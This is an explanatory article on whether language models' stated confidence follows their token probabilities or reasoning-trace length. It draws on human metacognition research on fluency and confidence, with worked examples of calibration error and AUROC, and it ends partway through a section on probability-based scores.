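# Whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its token probabilities or the compute it spends

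## What it means for stated confidence to track an internal signal

A language model's stated confidence is the probability it reports that one of its answers is right, either in words ("almost certain") or as a number ("85%"). Many people now ask language models questions whose answers they cannot easily check. Stated confidence can help them decide whether to rely on an answer or look for a second source, provided that answers given with higher confidence are right more often.

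People judge their own answers partly by how quickly and easily they come to mind, and in many settings quick answers are more often correct. Language models have two similar signals. A model assigns a probability to each word or piece of a word as it writes, and a high probability resembles an answer that comes easily. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and long reasoning resembles hesitation. It is an open question how closely a model's stated confidence follows either signal, and whether either is reliable enough to base that confidence on.

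Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) point out in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* that most deployed models do not expose their token-level probabilities. Researchers who want to look inside a model therefore use open models, whose parameters (the numbers the model learned in training) anyone can download. Most of the open models in this research have about 32 billion parameters or fewer, so most of the findings below may not carry over to the largest closed models.

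### Tokens and their probabilities

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. A token v with logit z(v) receives

p(v) = exp(z(v)/τ) / Σ exp(z(u)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary and τ, the temperature, is a setting that the user or developer chooses. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) lays out, the program draws one token at random from these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the whole process for the next one.

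Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 4, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. At temperature 2 they are 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more probable. At temperature 0 the program always takes the token with the highest logit. A token's probability therefore depends on the temperature, and a study has to report the temperature at which it measured the probabilities.

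An answer usually has several tokens, and its sequence probability is the product of their probabilities, each computed from the preceding text. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give a product of only 0.35, which makes long answers look doubtful because of their length. Researchers therefore often average the log probabilities of the tokens, which in this example corresponds to a probability of 0.9. The score still depends on how the answer is worded. For a question about lenses in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026), the sequence likelihood was 0.82 for the correct answer "Concave", but 0.59 for both the equally correct "Concave lens" and the wrong answer "Convex".

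Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem, because the answer is a single letter and the model produces a probability for each of A, B, C and D. For open questions, Steyvers and Peters (2025) describe another method in their review, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*. The experimenter shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true or false, and takes the probability of the token "true" as the score. Steyvers and Peters class this as an implicit measure, because the researcher infers the model's confidence and the model never reports it. They also class output consistency as implicit. To measure it, the experimenter asks the model the same question many times and records how heavily the responses concentrate on one answer, whether or not that answer is correct.

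### Asking a model how confident it is

Experimenters can ask a model for its confidence in several ways, the simplest of which is to request a number. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), the experimenters request an integer between 0 and 100 in a separate call after the answer, explain that 70 means moderately confident, and forbid any reasoning. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) also use a 0-to-100 scale in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, but they tell the model to reason through the question, assess its confidence by evaluating that reasoning, and then give the answer and number together. In another prompt, they ask the model for its five best guesses with a confidence for each.

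In a second format, the model chooses from a fixed set of classes. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) lists ten, from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Devic and colleagues use a similar scale and convert each class to the midpoint of its range, so "Very good chance" (0.7–0.8) becomes 0.75.

In the loosest format, the model hedges in its own words. One prompt in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) tells the model to answer in a sentence and to convey any uncertainty by "precisely hedging" the answer. Researchers then have to turn the hedges into numbers. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the usual ways: values that human annotators assign to particular expressions, a mapping learned from a small set of examples,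 or a second language model that scores each hedge in context. It also warns that hedges may reflect a communication style the model learned in training. If so, two models with the same knowledge could sound very different.

Models can favor certain numbers when they state their confidence. Devic and colleagues let the open reasoning model Skywork-OR1 choose any integer from 0 to 100, and across ten datasets it gave only multiples of 5, with 85 and 95 especially common. Stated confidence also depends on how it is requested. *Calibration Is Not Enough* compares requests for a number from 0 to 1, a number from 0 to 10, and a phrase, and finds that larger models' answers are more consistent across these formats.

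Whatever the format, a model generates its stated confidence token by token, like any other text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses this fact to measure the probability that the model gives to each possible reply from "0%" to "100%". The probability of such a reply is different from the probability of the answer it describes. For example, a model might give the answer "B" a probability of 0.6 and then give the reply "90%" a probability of 0.4. The research covered here examines whether the stated 90% is related to the 0.6.

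### Compute per answer

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations that a model carries out. To produce one token, a model passes the text through its network once. Each parameter in the network takes part in one multiplication and one addition, as *CWM* (2025) notes in deriving the cost, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) adds a second term:

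operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width.

The second term covers attention, the step in which the model relates the current token to earlier ones. Context length is the number of tokens in the text, and width is how many numbers represent each token inside the network. LLaMA 2-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters, has 40 layers and a width of 5,120. Its first term is 26 billion operations. The second adds 0.4 billion at a context length of 1,000 tokens and 3.4 billion, or 13% of the first term, at 8,192 tokens.

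The formula doesn't depend on how hard the token is. A dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, uses as much compute on a comma as on the decisive digit of a calculation at the same position in the text. A standard dense model can use more compute on an answer only by writing more tokens, so the compute for an answer is roughly 2N times the number of tokens. In a reasoning model, most of those tokens usually belong to the reasoning trace, the text it writes before the final answer. This is why researchers measure compute per answer by the length of the trace in tokens.

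Response time might seem the more natural counterpart to human speed, but much of it has nothing to do with the question. Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, models the time per token on a single processor as the larger of two quantities:

time per token = max(p × N / B, 2 × N × b / C).

The first is the time it takes to read the parameters from memory, where p is the number of bytes per parameter and B is the memory bandwidth. The second is the time for the arithmetic, where C is the speed of the processor and b is the batch size, the number of requests the machine serves at once. Spreading the model over several processors shortens both times but adds communication delays. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, works through the example of LLaMA 2-13B on eight of Google's TPU v5e chips, with 8,192 tokens of stored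 context per request. In theory, a token takes at least 4.98 milliseconds when the machine serves one request and 20.30 milliseconds when it serves sixteen. An answer of 1,000 tokens would therefore take about 5 seconds on its own and 20 seconds alongside fifteen other requests, even though its text and the compute spent on it would be the same.

### Four conditions

The claim that a model's stated confidence tracks an internal signal bundles together several claims that can come apart. Four conditions separate them:

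- Validity: the signal predicts whether the answer is right.
- Availability: the process that produces the report has access to the signal.
- Utilization: the report depends on the signal.
- Calibration: the report puts the signal on the right scale, so that 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 70% are right.

The vocabulary of cues, their validity and their utilization comes from research on how people judge their own answers.

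A model can make full use of a signal that isn't valid, meaning one that doesn't predict whether its answers are correct. For example, a model might write longer traces for wordier questions, even though wordiness is unrelated to difficulty. Suppose it states 60% confidence after a long trace and 74% after a short one, and produces equally many of each. Its average confidence is 67%, which matches its accuracy if it answers 67% of the questions correctly. But accuracy is 67% in both groups, so each stated confidence is off by 7 points. Confidence that varies only with an uninformative signal can match accuracy on average, but not at each confidence level.

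A model's stated confidence can correlate with a signal that is unavailable to the model, and this is hard to notice from outside. On a machine that serves no one else, response time is nearly proportional to trace length. If answers with short traces are more often right, so are fast answers. A model that bases its stated confidence on trace length will therefore produce reports that also correlate with response time, and they may be well calibrated. An observer would see that response time predicts correctness and that the reports match it, but the model has no clock, so its reports cannot depend on response time.

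Utilization fails when a model has a good signal available but bases its stated confidence on something else. For example, a model might state 90% confidence for every question about capital cities and 60% for every question about medieval law. If those figures match its accuracy in the two subjects, its stated confidence is calibrated. But within each subject, answers with longer reasoning traces may be more likely to be wrong, and the stated confidence doesn't reflect that.

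Stated confidence can track an internal signal and still be badly calibrated. A model might state 99% confidence after short reasoning traces and 95% after long ones, while its accuracy falls from 75% to 50%. Trace length is then a valid signal available to the model, and stated confidence depends on it and moves in the right direction, but both stated values are far too high.

A correlation between stated confidence and an internal signal doesn't establish that the model uses the signal to state its confidence. Hard questions tend to contain signs of difficulty, such as obscure names, which could both lower stated confidence directly and lead to a long reasoning trace. Confidence and trace length would then be correlated even if neither depended on the other. To show dependence, an experimenter has to change the signal while keeping the question and answer the same, then check whether the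 stated confidence changes.

### What a model can access of its own processing

Whether a signal is available to later steps depends on what carries over from one token to the next. In the standard procedure, as Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, the model computes probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and the program draws one token and discards the probabilities. The next step receives only that token's embedding, a list of numbers that the program looks up in a table, as *N-GRPO* (2026) also describes. The table has one entry per token, so "Canberra" enters the next step in the same form whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99.

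Besides the chosen tokens, the program keeps some of the intermediate values, called activations, that each layer computes as the network processes a token. It stores them in the KV cache. How To Scale Your Model explains that later tokens use this cache through attention, so the program doesn't have to process the earlier text again. The cache doesn't include the network's final output, from which the logits are computed, but it does include values from the layers leading up to it. Those values could preserve information about how strongly the model favoured an answer, and experiments on open models have found that activations just after the answer carry information about the model's confidence.

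The text fully determines these activations, because each pass is a function of the preceding tokens. Kumaran and colleagues rely on this in their experiments when they paste the model's earlier answer into a new prompt. Given the same question and answer, the model recomputes exactly the activations it had during the original generation, but it cannot look up the probabilities themselves in a stored record.

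Leaving the probabilities out of the model's input is a design choice. Mixture of Inputs, a method from Zhuang and colleagues, feeds back a blend of the chosen token's embedding and those of the other candidate tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The other candidates get more weight when the probabilities are more spread out. Across 16 combinations of model and task, using open models with 27 to 49 billion parameters, the method raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points. Feeding back the probabilities alone, without extra weight on the chosen token, usually made results worse. The average score of the reasoning model QwQ-32B, for example, fell from 72.9% to 61.0%. The experiments measured accuracy rather than stated confidence, but they show that a model can take in its own output probabilities when the program passes them on.

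Elapsed time is a less plausible signal for stated confidence to track. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* that a model takes in nothing from outside while it generates text. Without timestamps in the text, it could estimate elapsed time only from the number of tokens, and only if it had information about its own speed. People use response time to judge how confident others are, but Steyvers and Peters suggest, in the preprint of their review, that models probably do not use such cues in the same way.

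The reasoning trace, by contrast, is text that stays in the context while the model writes its answer and its confidence, so its length is available to the model at least roughly. Wang and colleagues gave six open models 300 pairs of chatbot responses of clearly different length, told them that the same system had written both at constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. The models were right in 67% to 92% of cases, and in 93% to 100% when the prompt included the token counts. So models can judge the length of a text, but imperfectly. They were also comparing two responses from other systems, which is a different task from judging whether their own trace is long for a question of its kind.

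The way an experimenter asks for confidence can also remove the reasoning trace from the model's context. In Devic and colleagues' prompts, the reasoning, answer and confidence form one continuous text. The class prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* instead presents the question, the options and the earlier answer in a new request. If a reasoning model had written 5,000 tokens before that answer, the new request would contain none of them, so it would be unsurprising if the stated confidence didn't track the trace's length.

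### Calibration error and AUROC

Calibration error, one of two measures that recur in this research, measures how far stated confidence is from observed accuracy. To calculate it, researchers sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the answers. An error of zero means that average confidence equals accuracy in every group.

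AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and an AUROC of 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it works for any score, including a count of tokens.

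As an example, a reasoning model might give four right answers, with traces of 200, 300, 500 and 900 tokens, and two wrong answers, with traces of 400 and 800. Pairing each right answer with each wrong one gives eight pairs. The right answer has the shorter trace in five of them: both pairs with the 200-token answer, both with the 300-token answer, and the pair of 500 and 800 tokens. If shorter traces are taken to predict right answers, the AUROC of trace length is therefore 5/8, or 0.625.

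Now let the model state a confidence for each of the six, in one of four ways:

| Stated confidence | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 95% every time | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 67% every time | 0.5 | 0.00 |
| 99% up to 600 tokens, 95% beyond | 0.625 | 0.31 |
| 75% up to 600 tokens, 50% beyond | 0.625 | 0.00 |

A constant 95% ties every pair, which gives a ranking score of 0.5, and it overstates the accuracy of four in six by 28 points. A constant 67% removes the calibration error but doesn't help a reader find the two wrong answers. The last two reports use the trace. Three of the four answers with up to 600 tokens are right, as is one of the two longer ones. Stating 99% for the shorter group and 95% for the longer one puts the groups in the correct order but overstates their accuracies by 24 and 45 points, a weighted average gap of 0.31. Stating 75% and 50% keeps the order and matches the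 accuracies, but only because those percentages were calculated from the same six answers, and they would not fit new answers as closely.

Devic and colleagues give an example opposite to the constant 67%. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 60% for every right answer and 50% for every wrong one separates the two perfectly, yet has a calibration error of 0.43. They found a milder mismatch between calibration and separation when they tested Skywork-OR1 on the diagnostic questions in the MediQ dataset. When the model chose from classes such as "Highly likely", its stated confidence clustered around its overall accuracy, and the calibration error was very low but the AUROC was 0.63. The AUROC rose to 0.71 when the model used numbers from 0 to 100, but the calibration error was higher.

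Poor calibration is also easier for an outsider to repair than poor discrimination. Given a set of answers already marked right or wrong, an outsider can measure the accuracy at each level of stated confidence and replace the stated level with that accuracy. Devic and colleagues note that this removes the calibration error and leaves AUROC largely unchanged. If a model always states the same confidence, relabelling cannot make its reports distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

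Steyvers and Peters caution that AUROC depends partly on how well the model does the underlying task, so a rise in AUROC may reflect better answers rather than better self-assessment. AUROC is also unstable in small samples. If the right answer that took 900 tokens had taken only 350, the right answer would have been the shorter one in seven of the eight pairs, and the AUROC would have been 0.875.

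## How people use speed and ease to judge their own answers

Since at least the 1960s, psychologists have studied how people judge their own memory. In some experiments, people rate their confidence in an answer they have just given, which is the closest human counterpart to a model's stated confidence. In others, people study something, such as a pair of words, and estimate the chance that they will recall it later. Much of the detailed evidence on speed and ease comes from these estimates, called judgments of learning, which predict a future answer rather than assess one already given.

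### Reading a memory or inferring its strength

According to an early theory called direct access, people sense how strong a memory is and report what they sense. The idea is attractive because it fits the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which, as Koriat, Nussinson and colleagues (2008) describe it, a person searching for a word may feel that they have detected it and are about to recall it. Direct access would also explain why people's judgments are often accurate, because the memory's strength would determine both the judgment and the later recall.

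Koriat (1997), in *Monitoring One's Own Knowledge During Study*, defends a different account, called cue utilization. On this account people cannot read off the strength of a memory. They infer it from cues that usually accompany good memory, and they go wrong when the cues mislead them. Koriat distinguishes three classes of cues:

- Intrinsic cues are features of the material, such as how closely the two words in a pair are related.
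- Extrinsic cues concern the conditions of study, such as how often and for how long a person sees the pair, or what technique they use to memorize it.
- Mnemonic cues come from the person's own experience with the item, such as how familiar it seems, how easily it comes to mind, or whether they recalled it last time.

Fluency, or ease of processing, is a mnemonic cue. The number of times a person has seen a pair can affect the judgment in two ways. The person may reason that seeing the pair twice is better than seeing it once. Or the second exposure may make the pair easier to process, and the person responds to that ease without reasoning about it.

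Koriat compared the two theories in four experiments with Hebrew word pairs. If people sense the strength of a memory, anything that strengthens it should raise their judgments and their recall by similar amounts. In the first experiment, 32 students studied 50 pairs for five seconds each and judged their chance of recalling the second word when shown the first. The pairs ranged from cow–milk, which other students had rated as very easy to remember, to citizen–fox. Students recalled 29 percentage points more of the easy pairs than of the hard ones, and their judgments were 35 points higher for the easy pairs. Half of the students then repeated the study and test with the same list. Their recall rose by 30 points, but their judgments rose by only 16.

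In the second experiment, 24 students went through 70 pairs four times. From the first round to the last, recall rose by 40 points and judgments rose by 28. Half of the students heard a tone whenever they gave a wrong answer or no answer. The tone brought their average judgment close to their average recall (65% against 67%), but their judgments still rose less than their recall over the rounds. In the third experiment, some pairs appeared once and others two or three times in a single list. Judgments matched recall for pairs shown once but were lower than recall for pairs shown more often. In the fourth, Koriat varied how long each pair stayed on the screen. Increasing the time from two seconds to eight raised recall by 10 points and judgments by 4.

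Item difficulty showed no such consistent gap. It affected judgments more than recall in the first experiment, both about equally in the second and third, and recall more than judgments in the fourth (51 points against 42). In the fourth experiment, judgments reflected about four fifths of the effect of difficulty but only two fifths of the effect of study time. A tendency to avoid the ends of the scale would shrink both effects, so it does not explain this difference. Direct access does not explain why people would sense one source of memory strength so much better than another.

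Practice also changed what the judgments depended on. Koriat measured this with the gamma correlation, a common measure in this research. Like AUROC, gamma compares every recalled item with every forgotten one, but it leaves out ties, the pairs with equal judgments. It is the share of the remaining pairs in which the recalled item had the higher judgment, minus the share in which the forgotten item did. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for chance. When there are no ties, AUROC equals (1 + gamma)/2, so a gamma of 0.5 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.75.

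Over the four rounds of the second experiment, the gamma correlation between judgments and recall rose from 0.66 to 0.89, while the correlation between judgments and the relatedness of the words fell from 0.93 to 0.73. The students became more underconfident on average, but they got better at telling which pairs they would recall. Koriat also predicted each student's recall from another student's judgments. In the first round, this worked almost as well as using the student's own judgments (0.63 against 0.66), but by the fourth it worked much worse (0.58 against 0.89). The later judgments must have drawn on something particular to each student, which fits a shift from features of the words to mnemonic cues.

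### Time spent studying and time spent retrieving

Speed can help people judge their own recall only if it predicts recall and they use it. Koriat and Ma'ayan (2005), in *The effects of encoding fluency and retrieval fluency on judgments of learning*, measured both for study speed and retrieval speed. In their first experiment, 27 students studied 90 word pairs at their own pace. After a delay, the students saw the first word of a pair, tried to produce the second within eight seconds, and then estimated their chance of recalling it on a final test. The computer recorded how long they studied each pair and how long they took to retrieve the second word.

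Students gave lower judgments to pairs they had studied for longer, and they did recall fewer of those pairs. They recalled 69% of the pairs on which they had spent less than their median time and 60% of the others. Study time and retrieval time mattered at different moments. In the table, the two middle columns give Pearson correlations and the last gives gamma. The figures for retrieval time include only pairs for which the student produced a word.

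| Delay after study | Study time and judgment | Retrieval time and judgment | Retrieval time and final recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1 second | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.07 |
| about 60 seconds | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.50 |
| about 215 seconds | −0.10 | −0.44 | −0.53 |

One second after study, nearly every student could still produce the word, so retrieval time barely predicted performance on the final test, and students' judgments hardly followed it. After a minute, it predicted recall well and their judgments followed it closely. Their judgments also became more accurate, perhaps as a result, with the gamma correlation between judgment and final recall rising from 0.43 at the shortest delay to 0.70 at the longest. Koriat and Ma'ayan doubt that students deliberately chose the better cue. They suggest that people use the most noticeable cue, which is the effort of studying just after study and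 the effort of retrieval later. It remains unexplained why the most noticeable cue should also be the most valid.

Koriat and Ma'ayan stress that these data are correlational. A pair such as citizen–fox looks hard, and that alone could lead people to study it longer and give it a lower judgment. Koriat (2008) addressed this problem by pairing words at random for each student, so that few pairs had an obvious connection. Longer study still predicted poorer recall. When 20 students studied such pairs in four rounds, gamma between study time and recall strengthened to −0.58 by the last round, equivalent to an AUROC of about 0.79 when short study time is used to predict recall. The students' judgments also came to depend more on study time across the rounds. In a further experiment, ten judges each received an earlier participant's list and estimated how easy the pairs would be for that participant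 to recall. Their estimates were unrelated to what the participant had recalled (an average correlation of −0.03), so the pairs did not differ in difficulty in a way that other people could see.

Koriat also made half of the pairs easier by showing them to students once before the main task. On the first test, students recalled 43% of these pairs and 22% of the others, and they needed fewer rounds to learn the pairs they had already seen. Students gave lower judgments to pairs that took more rounds, and for a given number of rounds, having seen a pair beforehand made no significant difference to its judgment. So people seem to base their judgments on how easily they learned something, regardless of what made it easy.

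It is less clear why easily learned material should be easier to recall, though learners can benefit from the correlation without knowing the reason. Familiar, simple or predictable material may be easier both to learn and to remember, in which case learning speed is a by-product of those features. Randomly paired words can also differ in ways that matter to only one person, for example by happening to fit one of their memories. Koriat does not rule out an inherent link between ease of learning and retention, but leaves its explanation to theories of memory.

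### How quickly children choose an answer

Confidence in an answer also depends on how quickly a person reaches it. In *Choice latency as a cue for children's subjective confidence*, Koriat and Ackerman (2010) asked 60 Israeli schoolchildren 40 general knowledge questions with two possible answers each. They measured choice latency, the time from when the two answers appeared until the child confirmed a choice. The child then rated their confidence by moving a pointer along a scale from cold to hot.

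| | 2nd grade | 3rd grade | 5th grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average latency (seconds) | 10.1 | 7.9 | 4.5 |
| Average confidence | 79% | 77% | 82% |
| Correct answers | 74% | 79% | 85% |
| Gamma, latency and correctness | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.65 |
| Gamma, latency and confidence | −0.30 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

Children in every grade were more often right, and more confident, when they chose quickly. With ties ignored, speed separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.62 in second grade, 0.69 in third and 0.83 in fifth. Older children also relied more on speed. Average confidence hardly changed with age, so the improvement was almost entirely in how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

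In every grade, confidence predicted correctness better than latency did, so the children must have used other information as well. When Koriat and Ackerman statistically removed the effect of latency, the correlation between confidence and correctness fell from 0.32 to 0.29 in second grade and from 0.45 to 0.33 in fifth. Most of the relationship remained even among the oldest children. Koriat and Ackerman leave open whether the children responded to the time itself or to the effort of deciding.

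A second experiment tested whether the children acted on their confidence. Twenty second graders won a point for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, but they could leave answers out. Six kept every answer. The other fourteen tended to leave out the answers they were unsure of, and 77% of the answers they kept were right, compared with 59% of those they left out. In a third experiment, second and fifth graders played the same game without rating their confidence. They again kept quick answers more often than slow ones, and the fifth graders did so more consistently. The link between speed and confidence is therefore not just an effect of asking for a rating.

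### When wrong answers come easily

People who judge an answer by how easily it comes to mind will be misled when a wrong answer comes easily. In *Remembering Mistaken for Knowing* (1993), Kelley and Lindsay showed people right and wrong answers before a general knowledge test. People then gave both kinds of answer faster and with more confidence. For example, someone who has just read the word "Sydney" may give that wrong answer faster when asked for the capital of Australia.

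The experimenters changed how easily the answers came to mind, so the experiment is better evidence that ease affects confidence than a correlation between speed and confidence would be. It doesn't completely isolate speed, since an answer someone has just read may also seem more familiar. Either way, confidence rose for a reason unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Some questions mislead people even when no experimenter has manipulated them. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), Koriat separated questions that most people answer correctly from questions that most people get wrong. People who chose the right answer were more confident than people who chose the wrong one on the first group of questions, but less confident on the second. Confidence followed the most common answer, whether or not it was correct, which Koriat calls the consensuality principle. On this view,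 confidence usually predicts correctness in experiments because most experiments use questions that most people get right.

Koriat explains the pattern in *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (2012). In the model, a person who faces a question with two answers draws a small sample of considerations from memory, such as associations, images or half-remembered facts. Each consideration favors one of the answers. The person chooses the answer that most of the sample favors and bases their confidence on how strongly the sample agrees. Koriat measures this agreement as

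self-consistency = 1 − √(p × q),

where p is the share of the sample that favors the chosen answer and q is the remaining share. In a sample of seven considerations, a split of four to three gives 0.51, a split of six to one gives 0.65, and full agreement gives 1.

Confidence follows the majority because people with similar experience draw on largely the same pool of considerations. Suppose that 70% of the considerations in the pool favor Sydney and that each person draws seven at random. By the binomial distribution, 87% of people will choose Sydney, with an average of 74% of their sample in its favor. The other 13% will choose Canberra, with average support of 61%. The people who give the right answer are therefore less confident than those who give the wrong one. If 70% of the pool favored the right answer instead, the people who answer correctly would be more confident.

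The model also explains why people are more confident in answers they reach quickly. When the considerations agree, a person can settle on an answer sooner and is more confident in it. People might notice their speed and take it as a sign of agreement, or the agreement might determine their confidence directly. Kelley and Lindsay's result also fits the model if reading "Sydney" adds a consideration in favor of that answer. The agreement within one person's sample of considerations resembles the consistency of a language model's outputs.

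### Two kinds of effort

People's judgments can rise with study time when someone else sets it. In their second experiment, Koriat and Ma'ayan showed half of the pairs for 3 seconds and half for 12. Judgments rose with study time, from 51% to 58%, and recall rose too. Students who chose their own study times had spent longer on harder pairs, but the times set by the experimenters didn't depend on difficulty, and the longer one gave students more opportunity to learn. Likewise, if a reasoning model's trace is long because a user set a large reasoning budget, its length isn't a sign that the question is hard.

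People can also choose to work harder on something. Koriat, Maayan and Nussinson (2006) offered students a larger reward for recalling some items than others. According to Koriat's 2008 summary, students studied the high-reward items for longer and judged themselves more likely to recall them. Among items with the same reward, however, the longer students studied an item, the less likely they thought they were to recall it. An analysis that ignored the rewards would have combined these opposite relationships into a single correlation and missed one of them.

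Koriat (2015), in *Knowing by Doing*, distinguishes data-driven effort, which an item requires, from goal-driven effort, which a person chooses to make for a purpose. Data-driven effort lowers confidence and goal-driven effort raises it, sometimes within a single task. People must therefore consider why they worked hard as well as how hard they worked. Someone who spends ten minutes on an exam question because it carries many marks has less reason for doubt than someone who spends ten minutes because nothing they try works.

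### Felt ease and beliefs about ease

The findings so far could reflect people's beliefs rather than a feeling of ease. People may believe that easy things are easier to remember and apply that belief when they notice that something took little time. Psychologists including Mueller, Tauber and Dunlosky argue that such beliefs account for much of what others attribute to fluency.

Critics of the fluency explanation cite experiments with print size. People expect to remember words in 48-point type better than words in 18-point type, and psychologists at first attributed this to fluency because large print seemed easier to read. But the two sizes turned out to be about equally easy to read, so the difference in judgments can be explained by a belief that large print is memorable, but not by ease. Defenders of fluency reply that this was a poor test of their view, because comparing two equally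 readable sizes cannot show what happens when one item really is easier to process than another.

Some people do believe that easily learned material is easier to remember. In Koriat's 2008 experiments, ten judges estimated how many repetitions word pairs would need to be learned and how easily they would be recalled. The judges expected pairs that needed fewer repetitions to be easier to recall, with an average correlation of −0.59 between the two estimates. They had not studied the pairs for a test, so they could not base their estimates on the experience of learning them. A learner who shares their belief could apply it to each pair after noticing how long it took to study. The correlation between study time and judgment is therefore compatible with both views.

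*Predicting One's Own Forgetting* (Koriat, Bjork and colleagues, 2004) gives further evidence that people often fail to apply beliefs they clearly hold. Participants predicted how much they would recall after different intervals. Although people know that memories fade, they expected to recall as much after a long interval as after a short one. Their predictions fell with time only when each person estimated recall for several intervals, which drew their attention to forgetting. Those predictions closely matched actual recall. People could not have predicted forgetting from how easily they processed the material during study, because that ease is the same whether the test takes place in ten minutes or a year.

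Koriat and Ma'ayan's experiment with fixed study times supports the same conclusion. Straight after studying, students could already have reasoned that 12 seconds of study are better than 3, but their judgments at that point rose by less than 2 points with the longer study time, although final recall rose by 10. After a delay, when students could experience how easily the word came back, their judgments rose by about 9 points. Students who retrieved a word at a given speed gave it nearly the same judgment whether they had studied it for 3 seconds or 12, so the extra time seems to have raised their judgments mainly by making retrieval faster.

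People can use both beliefs and felt ease to judge what they have learned. They can't work out from a general belief which of sixty randomly paired words they have learned, so they must draw on their own experience with each pair. But a belief may determine what they conclude from that experience, for example whether they take a long study time to mean that the pair was hard or that they learned it thoroughly.

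### When speed is a reliable cue

According to *Mending metacognitive illusions in JOLs*, people misjudge their memory when they rely on invalid cues and when they neglect valid ones. Students, for example, give too little weight to repetition, which is a valid cue. The greater risk with speed is relying on it when it isn't valid, and its validity depends on several conditions.

Retrieval speed is a good cue to later performance only when it reflects the ability that the later test measures. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) had people answer general knowledge questions and then predict whether they would recall each answer later without seeing the question again. People expected to recall the answers that had come to them quickly, but they were more likely to recall the slow ones. Koriat and Ma'ayan point out that their own final test showed students the first word of each pair again,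 and students more often recalled the words they had retrieved quickly.

The person also has to experience the difficulty before making the judgment. Kelley and Jacoby (1996) found that people who had solved an anagram could predict fairly well how hard others would find it. People who saw the solution alongside the anagram predicted less well, presumably because they had never had to search for it. A similar problem arises when people see both words of a pair, because the second word can suggest a connection that people who see only the first won't think of.

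Speed also seems to be a better guide when people know something about the subject. In Koriat and Ackerman's experiment, it was a much better guide for fifth graders, who also knew more of the answers, and in Koriat's 2008 experiments it became a better guide as students practiced the list. But according to the consensuality principle, even well-informed people's quick answers may be wrong on questions where a misleading answer comes to most people's minds first.

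Speed is a better guide to differences between one person's answers than to differences between people, because people can be slow for different reasons. In the four-round experiment with randomly paired words, Koriat divided the students into slower and faster learners by their average study time. Within each group, students recalled more of the pairs they had studied for less time. Yet the slower learners recalled more overall, probably because they were more motivated and chose to study for longer. When Koriat instead measured learning speed by the number of rounds a student needed, the faster learners recalled more, which he attributes to differences in ability.

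The same caution applies when people use response time to judge how confident someone else is. Steyvers and Peters doubt that models use such cues as people do, but their doubt is only about judging others' confidence. It leaves open whether a model's confidence in its own answers depends on something comparable to ease.

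## How well token probabilities predict a correct answer

A language model's token probabilities help in judging its answers only if answers with higher probabilities are right more often. This holds whether or not the model uses those probabilities when it states its confidence. Similarly, how easily an answer comes to mind helps people judge it only if easy answers are right more often.

### The main scores

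Researchers compute several scores from token probabilities. In the formulas below, x is everything the model has read or written before the answer, and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the answer.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Option probability | p(chosen letter) / Σ p(letter), summed over the options |
| Sequence probability | p(y₁ given x) × p(y₂ given x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ given x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁) |
| Length-normalized log-probability | (1/n) × log(sequence probability) |
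| Entropy at one position | −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v |
| P(True) | p("True") / (p("True") + p("False")) |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens. It is 0 when one token is certain and 0.69 (using natural logarithms) when two each have a probability of 0.5. Unlike the other scores, it doesn't depend on which token the program drew. If the model strongly favors one token but the program draws an unlikely one, the drawn token's probability and the entropy are both low.

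*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) notes that a score like P(True), where the model judges its own answer, can handle questions with several correct answers because the model doesn't have to split its probability among them.

Suppose a model answers the question "Who painted *Guernica*?" For the first token, it gives "Pablo" a probability of 0.50, "Picasso" 0.30, "Salvador" 0.12 and "Joan" 0.08. After "Pablo", it gives "Picasso" 0.96 and "Ruiz" 0.04, and every later token has a probability of 1. The sequence probability of "Pablo Picasso" is then 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48. Its length-normalized log-probability is (−0.693 − 0.041)/2 = −0.367, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 0.69 per token.

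| Answer | Sequence probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pablo Picasso | 0.48 | 0.69 |
| Picasso | 0.30 | 0.30 |
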